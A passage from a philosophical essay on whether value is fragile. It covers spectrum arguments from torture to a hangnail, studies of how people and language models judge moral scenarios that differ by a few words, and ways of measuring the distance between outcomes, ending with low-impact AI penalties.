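- *Finite spectrum.* There is a finite series of pain intensities that runs from torture down to a mild hangnail, in which each is only just perceptibly milder than the one before.
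- *Trade-offs.* A slightly milder pain is worse than a given pain if it lasts long enough.
- *Transitivity.* If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

A series of pains could run from two years of torture to a hangnail in 100 steps, each making the pain milder but doubling its duration. The hangnail would then last about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> years. If doubling the duration always more than makes up for the milder pain, each pain in the series is worse than the one before, so by transitivity the hangnail is worse than the torture. Many people can't believe this. Temkin noted that anyone who thinks doubling is too little can multiply by three, five or ten instead.

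Derek Parfit's population example begins with ten billion people who have excellent lives. At each step, everybody's quality of life drops slightly but the population grows a great deal, and each step seems to be an improvement. The series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who thinks this outcome is much worse than the original must accept that these slight changes together led from a good outcome to a bad one.

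Temkin thought that such arguments give us strong reason to doubt transitivity, though he was reluctant to abandon it. Pummer replied that abandoning it wouldn't solve the problem. We can compare each intensity of pain directly with two years of torture and ask whether pain of that intensity would be worse if it lasted long enough. The answer is yes for pain as intense as the torture, since three years of it are worse than two, and no for hangnail pain, if we reject Temkin's unbelievable conclusion. So somewhere in between there must be two intensities that feel almost the same, where a long enough pain is worse than the torture at one intensity, but no length of pain is worse at the slightly milder one.

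Whether that means a sharp drop in value depends on why the answer changes. One possibility is that extra duration matters less and less, up to a limit. As an invented example, let the badness of a pain with intensity $I$ that lasts $t$ years be

$$b(I,t)=I\,(1-2^{-t}).$$

Two years of torture at intensity 100 have a badness of 75. Seven years of pain at intensity 76 are enough to exceed this, but no number of years at intensity 75 is enough, because the badness approaches 75 without reaching it. Whether a longer pain can be worse than the torture therefore changes between intensities 76 and 75, even though $b$ never differs by more than 1 between equally long pains at those intensities.

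But this formula implies that a million years of torture is hardly any worse than twenty years. Pummer considers it virtually undeniable that a vastly longer pain is vastly worse, at least in terms of duration.

The other possibility is that there is no limit to how much duration can matter, but a slight drop in intensity can outweigh any amount of it. This does produce a cliff, since a barely perceptible drop in intensity can matter more than a billion extra years. Pummer calls this a fanaticism about slight differences in intensity.

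One could also accept that a long enough hangnail is worse than torture. If badness were simply intensity times duration ($I\times t$) and a hangnail had an intensity of 1, then 201 years of it would be worse than two years of torture at 100. Badness would then have no sudden jumps, and it could grow without limit as duration increased. Pummer doesn't settle on an answer, but he is open to the possibility that accepting the hangnail result is the least implausible option.

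### Blurred lines and missing comparisons

Spectrum arguments look like the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives a version with a row of 1,000 people, starting at 2.5 metres tall, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall, yet the last person, at 1.5 metres, isn't tall. The usual explanation is that "tall" is vague. Thomas suggests that "better than" may be vague in the same way.

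To show that this can work with trade-offs, he invents a relation between pleasures. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. If we start with an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly lower the intensity slightly while doubling the duration, each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. But the last is barely noticeable, so it is never ecstatic and can't outdo the first. The puzzle clearly comes from the vagueness of the word "ecstatic".

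Thomas illustrates the solution with *supervaluationism*, a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable sharp meanings and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. If "ecstatic" has 100 sharp meanings, each putting the cut-off at a different one of 100 steps, then the claim that one particular step makes no difference is true on 99 of them, which would explain why we find it so convincing. But the claim that no step makes a difference is false on all 100.

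Pummer objects that a jump in value is no easier to believe when its location is indeterminate. He imagines a hundred worlds exactly alike in their natural properties, ninety-nine of them very good and one not good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which world is the exception wouldn't make this easier to believe. He also doubts the comparison with heaps. "Heap" and "not a heap" can be two ways of describing the same pile of sand, but he argues that whether one population is better than another is more than a choice of words.

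He is right that, on this theory, every sharp meaning still has its own cut-off. But vagueness could affect how we should respond to neighbouring outcomes. Thomas mentions the idea that our attitudes should change smoothly as a claim goes from true to nearly true. We could then average over the sharp meanings, which would turn a drop of 1 that might fall at any of 100 steps into 100 drops of 0.01.

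Other philosophers reply that some outcomes can't be ranked in the usual way. Ruth Chang calls two things *on a par* when neither is better and they aren't equally good, and Parfit described such comparisons as imprecise. If a long, mild pain is on a par with the slightly more intense pain next to it in the sequence, the chain of "worse than" breaks without any sudden drop in value. Pummer finds this only slightly less implausible than a sharp line, because a barely perceptible reduction in intensity could still stop any length of pain from being worse. Thomas adds that parity alone doesn't explain why each comparison had seemed so clear, and he thinks vagueness can help explain it.

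Incomparability would also affect how we state the fragility thesis, because if some outcomes are on a par, no single value function can rank them all correctly, and the difference in value between two such outcomes may have no exact size.

### One sharp drop or many small losses

Parfit observed that the greatest mass of milk might be found in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. Similarly, a slight loss for each of ten billion people may add up to more than a slight loss. Pummer accepts this objection and changes his population argument so that only one person's quality of life drops at a time. We can change Yudkowsky's examples in the same way.

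Take the future with 1,000 different episodes, and replace them one at a time with copies of the best. After 999 replacements, only the one experience is left. Let $w_0$ be the varied future, with its value scaled to 1, and let $w_{999}$ be the repetitive one, which Yudkowsky would put near 0. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step:

$$u(w_0)-u(w_{999})=\sum_{i=1}^{999}\bigl[u(w_{i-1})-u(w_i)\bigr]\approx 1.$$

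At least one step must therefore reduce the value by about 0.1% or more, but no step has to reduce it by more than that. If the losses are spread evenly, the repetitive future is nearly worthless and similarity-based supervenience still holds, because the large loss of value comes with a large change in the outcome. Someone who thinks the value drops suddenly has to say that one particular replay, perhaps the 400th, causes most of the loss.

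The same method works for the loss of consciousness. We can imagine replacing a billion people one by one with unconscious duplicates, if such duplicates are possible. If the people's lives are equally good and the total value is the sum of the value of each life, each replacement removes a billionth of the total. The last replacement would remove much more only if having at least one witness were especially important, as Yudkowsky's remark about a universe with no one to witness it might suggest.

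Pummer considers a different case, in which a single person is very gradually anaesthetised. Intuitively, at every moment she either has some experience or has none, so at some point a minute physical change must end her consciousness altogether. But by then her experience may be so faint that hardly any value is left to lose. The drop in value would be large only if the faintest awareness were enough to give everything else in her life its full worth.

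## How people and language models judge cases that differ by a few words

Thought experiments about hangnails, loops of track and universes without witnesses depend on how people react to a few sentences. If those reactions are evidence about value, they should depend on what happens in the case, not on how it is worded. Psychologists have tested this on people for decades. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of it. Many people now ask these models for moral advice.

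The wording of a case can change a little or a lot, and so can the event it describes.

| | Small or no change in what happens | Large change in what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in wording | "He gave a stranger his coat" becomes "He gave a stranger his jacket" | "He cut off the elder's beard to shame him" becomes "to shave him" |
| Large change in wording | "The plan will save 200 of the 600" becomes "Under the plan, 400 of the 600 will die" | "He gave a stranger his coat" becomes "The soldiers shot the men who had surrendered" |

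A judgement should depend on the event described, not on the wording. It can go wrong by staying the same when a small edit changes the event, or by changing when only the wording has changed.

### To shame him, to shave him

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, closely matched people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings lie on a rising straight line. Some psychologists wondered whether models could replace human participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models did so well because their training text contained many sentences like those in the scenarios. They predicted that the models would misjudge sentences that look nearly the same but mean something else.

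They reworded 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70b, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange words were not errors, and some examples of rated scenarios. The researchers ran each query ten times and averaged the answers.

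| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 to +0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to +1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | +2.60 to −1.35 | +3.86 to +3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.78 to +1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
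| Copied a classmate's answers in a final exam | notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |
| Lashed his pony with a whip | with a blade of grass | −1.96 to −1.10 | −3.58 to −3.56 |
| Drove an hour out of their way to pick up a friend | a second out of their way | +3.14 to +3.01 | +3.78 to +3.76 |

People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, though only barely on one of them. GPT-4o-mini's did not change sign on any item. The next table gives the results for all 30.

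| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models agreed with people significantly less on the reworded items. The two GPT models also clearly kept closer to their original ratings than people did. For Llama and Centaur, that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

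They therefore tested Llama and Centaur further by predicting the rating of each reworded item from the rating of the original, first with a single regression line for people and model together, then with a separate line for each. If a model reacted to rewording as people do, the single line would fit about as well as separate lines. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (F = 5.47, p = 0.007) and Centaur (F = 6.36, p = 0.003). Centaur's extra training on human responses had made little difference.

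Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar text, not similar meaning. The beard and mosquito cases fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini did respond to some of the edits. Its ratings changed more than people's did when the exam answers became notes (1.43 points against 0.97) and when breaking a wounded combatant's hand became taking his hand (1.35 against 1.14). Four of the 30 items account for more than half of the total change in its ratings, so it seems to have responded to some changes of meaning but not to most of the others.

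The human ratings can't be treated as correct answers either. People rated an hour's detour to give a friend a lift almost the same as a one-second detour, perhaps because they thought any lift for a friend was kind, or because they skimmed over the word. They gave an average of +1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. They disagreed widely about that case, with a standard deviation of 2.67 compared with 1.01 for helping him across, and some may have misread the sentence. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contrast.

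The researchers chose pairs with similar wording but different meanings, so the average human shift of 2.20 points doesn't measure how often a small edit changes a moral judgement. The study also has no pairs that express the same meaning in different words, so it is hard to distinguish a model that misses changes of meaning from one that reacts weakly to everything.

All four models are much less capable than those of 2026, and later work has reached differing conclusions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares the result with a slightly more hopeful one by Lutz and colleagues, in which some models with carefully designed prompts came close to matching the spread of human answers on a range of social science tasks. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at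 least as well as human experts, if researchers question them under better conditions.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses a design closer to that of Schröder and colleagues, comparing pairs of closely matched scenarios in 14 models, each tested in two frames. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and frame, the gap between the two versions was larger when a harm fell on others than when the same harm fell on oneself, and it was smaller in none. So some models respond to a moral difference between closely matched texts, though most combinations showed no clear effect.

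People can also miss the effect of changing a single word. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models made similar mistakes when a one-word change to a problem about cause and effect reversed the right answer. These problems weren't moral ones, but the results make it harder to claim that only models mistake similar wording for similar meaning.

More capable models won't necessarily rate cases as people do. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study in which training models to be useful assistants also made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models. A model could therefore correctly identify that the lift door closed on a mosquito and still give a rating few people would.

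### When only the words change

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known example of the opposite failure, in which people judge the same outcomes differently because the wording has changed. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

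The two descriptions may not be strictly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. That reader has a good reason to prefer it to a plan under which 400 die. But anyone who takes the numbers as exact has ranked the same two options in opposite ways.

The order of cases can also affect people's judgments. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) found in *Putting the Trolley in Order* that people were more willing to accept turning the trolley onto Thomson's loop of track if they had just read about the plain side track than if they had just read about pushing a man to his death. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

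Language models react to even smaller changes in wording, ones that leave the outcomes the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each dilemma describes two cases with different victims, and the model must say which is better. Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", or reversed the order of the cases, and counted how often the model then preferred the case with the other victims.

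| Model | Changed its choice when the labels became (A) and (B) | Changed its choice when the cases swapped places | Made the same choice in all 16 versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

When the two cases swapped places, Mistral changed its answer more than half the time (the rate expected from random choice), because it tended to pick the same slot whatever was in it. The largest model changed its answers least often, and its most consistent choices were to save more lives and to save humans over pets. The models were much more accurate when people died in one case and were spared in the other, so their instability isn't just a failure to follow the instructions.

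Oh and Demberg also showed how a preference for a label can look like a moral preference. In an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, the option labelled "Case 1" spared the pets about three times as often as it spared the humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

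Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so they sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this noise. They took 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had another model rewrite each in several ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then decided who was at fault.

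| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| An explanation required before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |

Changes to trivial details had no effect beyond the noise, but retelling the story had a large effect. In one version, the narrator's "I" became "the main person". The researchers think a model may treat the point of view as a clue to the social situation, so a change in wording could alter how the model interprets the events.

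Some edits are hard to assign to a column of the first table. One man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models judged that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four judged him at fault. The events were the same, but he now seemed surer of himself, which might reasonably count against him.

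A yes-or-no verdict can also exaggerate sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model blames the narrator whenever its estimate of the narrator's fault exceeds 50%. A rewording that moves the estimate from 49% to 51% will reverse the verdict, while one that moves it from 60% to 90% will leave the verdict unchanged. The Reddit results fit this pattern, since rewording changed a model's verdict most often in disputes where its answers already varied. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

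### One death, and several ways to cause it

Researchers can test people more cleanly with the trolley cases, because they can vary one physical detail at a time and keep the number of deaths the same. In the *footbridge* case, a bystander can save five workmen only by pushing another man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. Most people disapprove of this, though most approve of turning a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person.

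In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues studied which details of the push people object to. About 600 people, recruited in public places in New York and Boston, each rated the moral acceptability of one of four versions of the case on a nine-point scale.

| How the man falls | Bystander is near him | Bystander touches him | Bystander's muscles move him |
|---|---|---|---|
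| A push with the hands | yes | yes | yes |
| A push with a pole | yes | no | yes |
| A trapdoor, with the switch beside him | yes | no | no |
| A trapdoor, with the switch far away | no | no | no |

Each version differs from the next in just one respect. The only detail that significantly affected people's ratings was whether the bystander's own muscles supplied the force that moved the man, which Greene and colleagues call *personal force*. Distance and touch had no significant effect. People rated pushing the man with the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than dropping him through the trapdoor with the switch beside him. The two sets of ratings still overlap a lot. If they follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the trapdoor would be more approving than a random person who read about the pole about 61% of the time.

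Another 91 people read about a speedboat that must lose a passenger before it can reach five drowning swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), they rated pushing him out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.3.

A further experiment varied intention. To save the five, the bystander has to run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch. In one version, he deliberately pushes a man out of his way, and the man falls to his death. In the other, he knocks the man off by running into him. People rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than the collision, so personal force seems to matter mainly when the agent means to use it on the victim.

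The same experiment included two versions of Thomson's loop. In one the man's body stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy weight behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is only a side effect. The ratings did not differ significantly. Earlier studies had found a difference, which Greene and colleagues attributed to the wording of the first version, which called the man himself a "heavy object". But when they reanalysed 19 older dilemmas, they found a difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, even without personal force (3.58 against 4.25 on the seven-point scale). Whether people object to using the man's body in the loop is therefore still unclear.

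Language models show the footbridge effect too, but its size depends on the prompt. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, favoured sacrificing the man in 43% to 71% of their answers, depending on how the prompt described the scenario. The models without this step never favoured it. An earlier study used a single prompt and found a difference about a tenth as large, perhaps because the prompt's phrasing made the models refuse to answer.

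### From judgements to values

These experiments show that judgements can be sensitive to small changes in a text, but outcome sensitivity concerns small changes in the outcome. Replacing "shame" with "shave" changes one letter, but it turns a man's public humiliation into a shave, so counting letters is a poor way to measure the distance between two outcomes. An advocate of similarity-based supervenience can accept all the human ratings that moved by three or four points, because in each of those pairs something important happens in only one of the two events.

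The trolley variants have similar outcomes, but participants in those experiments rated acts, and as with Thomson's extra track, a worse act needn't mean a worse outcome. The push is itself part of what happens, though, so one could count it as making the outcome worse. To learn whether people do count it, researchers would have to ask people a different question, such as how sorry they would be to learn that one event had happened rather than the other.

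Readers also don't always picture the outcome the text describes. Greene and colleagues asked people how likely the bystander's act was to really save five lives at the cost of one, and those who expected a worse result tended to find the act less acceptable. These people may have been judging a case in which the man dies without stopping the trolley. The evidence is limited, because people might have lowered their estimates afterwards to justify their disapproval.

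Another obstacle is that no point on the rating scale corresponds to an outcome that has lost almost all its worth. The move from −2.94 to +0.48 covers 43% of the range from "extremely unethical" to "extremely ethical", but this doesn't show how much value is at stake. Researchers could learn that by offering trade-offs, such as asking how many elders somebody would leave unshaven to spare one from being shamed. A fragility claim about whole futures would need comparisons between far larger outcomes, which people have much less practice making.

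It would also help to fill in the whole of the first table in one experiment. Let $r_{ij}$ be the average rating of event $i$ in wording $j$, with two events and two wordings of each. The effect of the event and the effect of the wording are

$$E=\tfrac12\bigl[(r_{21}+r_{22})-(r_{11}+r_{12})\bigr],\qquad F=\tfrac12\bigl[(r_{12}+r_{22})-(r_{11}+r_{21})\bigr].$$

Suppose people rate the shaming −3.0 in plain language and −2.6 in formal language, and the shaving +0.4 and +0.6. Then $E$ is 3.3 and $F$ is 0.3, so the ratings depend mostly on the event. Researchers still have to check that the two wordings describe the same event. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does this by measuring overlap in words separately from similarity in meaning. Its rewritten scenarios had an average similarity in meaning of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. But a language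 model produces these similarity scores, and Schröder and colleagues point out that language models have often treated opposites such as "good" and "bad" as very similar.

Even a stable judgement about the right event might not express what a person values on reflection. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) imagines a friend who calls from the tracks to ask for moral advice. You probably wouldn't reply that it depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. If you agree that this shouldn't matter, you have a reason to distrust your reaction to the push. Greene also suspects that the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming him as a side effect reflects the limits of our minds more than a deep moral truth. Many philosophers who have considered the same cases still accept that distinction.

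People who compare the two versions of the disease problem may well decide that they should have given the same answer to both, but hardly anyone who compares the neighbour with the mosquito will want to rate them the same.

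## How to measure the distance between two outcomes

Every claim of fragility compares two outcomes that are supposedly almost the same, so it needs a measure of how far apart they are. Grace doubted that we would lose everything if there were any distance between our description of a good future and what is truly good. Wentworth replied that nobody has said what "distance" means here. Two outcomes that are close in human concepts may be far apart in a machine's representation, and the reverse. Photographs of an oak at noon and at dusk show a person the same tree, though nearly every pixel differs. The sentences "the patient is now breathing" and "the patient is not breathing" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings.

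Wentworth allowed that outcomes close together in human concepts may usually have similar value. But he was sure that this isn't true of every representation, and he said that value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance. He also thought that nobody knows how to write down the human measure.

### Two ways to make the question trivial

Mathematicians usually expect a distance measure to obey three rules. The distance between two things is zero only if they are the same, it is equal in both directions, and a detour through a third thing is never shorter than the direct route. These rules exclude very few measures, so anyone can settle whether value is fragile by choosing a convenient one.

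Suppose we define the distance between two outcomes as the difference in their value:

$$d(w,w')=|u(w)-u(w')|.$$

Then no outcome within a distance $\delta$ of $w$ can differ from it in value by more than $\delta$, so outcome sensitivity is never above $\delta$, and no value function is fragile. Even if one wrong dial in a thousand makes an outcome worthless, that outcome is now a long way from the ideal one. (This measure breaks the first rule, because different outcomes of equal value are at distance zero. Adding a tiny constant to the distance between any two different outcomes repairs it.)

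Suppose we may choose any measure we like. Let $a$ be a wonderful outcome and $b$ a worthless one. Set the distance between them to 0.001, and the distance between every other pair of different outcomes to 1. This measure obeys all three rules, since every detour includes a step of length 1 and no direct route is longer than that. It places $a$ and $b$ very close together, and we can do the same for any two outcomes of different value. So every value function is fragile by some measure, unless it gives all outcomes the same value.

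That measure is obviously rigged, but rigging can be harder to spot. We can take any reasonable measure, find an outcome $c$ that is close to $a$, and swap $b$ and $c$, so that $b$ is now close to $a$. The new measure has the same pattern of distances as the old one, with two labels exchanged, so no rule about the pattern can exclude the new measure and keep the old one. To object to the new measure, we have to say something about what $a$, $b$ and $c$ contain.

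The fragility thesis is therefore substantive only if someone defines the distance between outcomes without reference to how good they are. They also have to say which distances count as small, because multiplying every distance by a thousand changes only the units.

Human concepts are not fully independent of value. People have words such as "rescue" and "murder" partly because they care about the difference. If value turns out to be robust when we measure distance in human concepts, this may be partly because those concepts already contain information about value.

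### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that statements of similarity were hopelessly ambiguous outside a particular context. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he considered judging how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. He treated each property as a class of things and proved that any two things share the same number of properties as any other two.

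Suppose the universe contains $n$ things, and every non-empty class of them counts as a property. To form a class that contains both $a$ and $b$, we choose whether to include each of the other $n-2$ things, so any two things share $2^{n-2}$ properties. In a universe of ten things, every pair shares 256 of the 1,023 possible properties. By this count, a good future is as similar to a ruined one as it is to another good one.

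The proof counts every arbitrary collection of things as a property. Goodman objected to counting only the important properties instead, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination. He also imagined three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

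Goodman compared similarity with motion, since we can't say whether something moves until we choose a frame of reference. But he thought the problem was worse for similarity. Once we say that two things are similar in being red, the word "similar" adds nothing to the fact that both are red. Similarly, someone who says that a future is "almost the same as a good one, except that nobody is conscious" could drop the word "almost" and argue about consciousness. That works for a single example, but a general claim about small changes still needs a way to rank changes by size.

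Psychologists have tried to describe how people do this. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed that people compare two objects by listing the features relevant to the task. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of objects $a$ and $b$, his *contrast model* gives their similarity as

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that both objects have, and the other two cover those that only one of them has. The numbers $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or more and can vary with the task.

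In this model, $a$ may be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$. Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Suppose a good future has ten features and a flawed one lacks one of them. Let the nine shared features have a prominence of 1 each and the missing one a prominence of 5, with $\theta=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The similarity of the flawed future to the good one is $9-2.5=6.5$, but the similarity of the good future to the flawed one is $9-5=4$. So whether two futures count as nearly the same can depend on which one we mention first.

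Tversky also doubted the rule about detours. In his example, which he based on William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all. The rule matters for spectrum arguments, such as the one that leads from torture to a hangnail. If it holds, a hundred steps of length $\delta$ can't take us farther than $100\delta$, but there may be no such limit if we measure distance by people's judgements of similarity.

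### One voyage and three changes

To see how much the choice of measure matters, imagine a ship that takes 500 passengers on a voyage of 100 days. The log gives the ship's position at noon each day, followed by a page of 2,000 characters about life on board. No two days are alike. Compare this voyage with three others:

- *Death.* On the last day, a man has a seizure. The log of the original voyage records that he "is now breathing", but here it records that he "is not breathing".
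- *Shift.* Everything happens as before, but one degree of latitude farther north.
- *Repetition.* The ship keeps to its original course, but life on board repeats the first day 99 times.

The simplest measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of changes from a fixed list that turn one description into the other. If each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character, the death takes one edit. The shift takes about 100, one digit for each day's latitude. The repetition takes edits to most of the 198,000 characters on the other 99 pages.

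*Information distance* depends on how long a program must be to turn one description into the other. Let $K(y|x)$ be the length of the shortest program that takes $x$ as input and produces $y$. This is no good as a distance by itself, because it isn't the same in both directions. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives the example of an empty string, which a very short program can produce from any text by deleting everything. By this one-way measure, an empty universe would be close to any paradise. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, therefore use the longer of the two directions:

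$$E(x,y)=\max\{K(x|y),\,K(y|x)\}.$$

They prove that, apart from a comparatively small term, this is the length of the shortest single program that can do both conversions.

For the death, the program needs 18 bits to specify one of the log's 200,000 positions and about five more to specify the new letter, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction. For the shift, it only has to add one degree to every latitude, or subtract one to reverse the change. For the repetition, a short program can copy the first page over all the others, but the program that reverses this must supply the 99 lost pages. If English text can be compressed to one bit per character, that takes about 198,000 bits.

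*Physical displacement* is the average distance between where people are in one outcome and where they are at the same moment in the other. If $x_i(t)$ is the position of passenger $i$ on day $t$, then

$$d(w,w')=\frac{1}{500\times100}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\sum_{t=1}^{100}|x_i(t)-x'_i(t)|.$$

The shift moves everybody 111 kilometres. The repetition moves people around the ship by, say, 50 metres on average. If the dead man spends one day 50 metres from where he would have been, the average distance moved is a millimetre.

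For *weighted features*, we can measure the distance as the total weight of the features that only one of the outcomes has. This comes from setting $\theta=0$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$ in Tversky's formula and dropping the minus sign. Suppose a passenger gives a weight of 10 to everyone surviving, 6 to the days being different, and 0 to the route. A surveyor who wants only to chart the route gives it a weight of 10 and everything else 0.

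In the table, "close" means less than 1,000 characters, 1,000 bits, one kilometre or one unit of weight.

| Measure | Death | Shift | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 character: close | about 100 characters: close | most of 198,000 characters: far |
| Information distance | well under 1,000 bits: close | well under 1,000 bits: close | about 198,000 bits: far |
| Physical displacement | 1 mm: close | 111 km: far | 50 m: close |
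| Features, passenger's weights | 10: far | 0: close | 6: far |
| Features, surveyor's weights | 0: close | 10: far | 0: close |

The outcome with the death is close to the original voyage by every measure except the one that uses the passenger's weights. This supports Wentworth's remark about simple measures, since a man's death is a great loss but the change is tiny by edit distance, information distance and displacement.

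Yudkowsky expected a mind without boredom to produce repetition. Repetition is close to the original by displacement, but about as far from it as possible by information distance. Someone who calls it a near miss is counting only the short instruction that produces it and leaving out the 99 lost pages.

Bennett and colleagues argue that information distance is a universal measure of similarity, because it counts two objects as close whenever any of a wide class of computable measures does. That makes it independent of value, but it also means that a great many pairs count as close. The distance doesn't depend on how long the program has to run, so a log encrypted with a short key is close to the original, even if nobody could read it without the key. A later paper, *Information Distance* (2012), describes a version scaled from 0 to 1, which researchers approximate with file-compression programs.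 In this version, similarity reflects the dominant feature that two objects share. In two long logs, that is likely to be the thousands of identical sentences, not the one about the man who died.

Only the passengers' weights match what the passengers care about, because the passengers chose them. If we weight each feature by how much it contributes to value, we are measuring distance by value again. If we weight all features equally, the result depends on how we divide up the list. Consciousness could be one entry among ten, but its loss would count as a much larger change if we listed sight, hearing, pain and fifty other kinds of experience separately. *On the similarity of features* raises a related objection to Tversky's model, that people identify features by judging which things are similar, so nobody can fix the list in advance.

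### What counts as a side effect

Engineers have had the same problem when trying to build an AI system that does its task without disrupting everything else. They can't list every kind of damage, so they have looked for a general measure of how much the system has changed the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the goal $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ represents its task (not a human value function, as elsewhere), $R$ is a penalty for its impact, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. They reject physical displacement as a measure of impact because everything an AI does or doesn't do will rearrange particles across the future. They write that it hardly matters if the president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

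Instead, they describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on the whole list. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, $X$ means that the AI was turned on and $\neg X$ that it wasn't, then one version of the penalty is

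$$R=\max_w|P(V_w|X)-P(V_w|\neg X)|.$$

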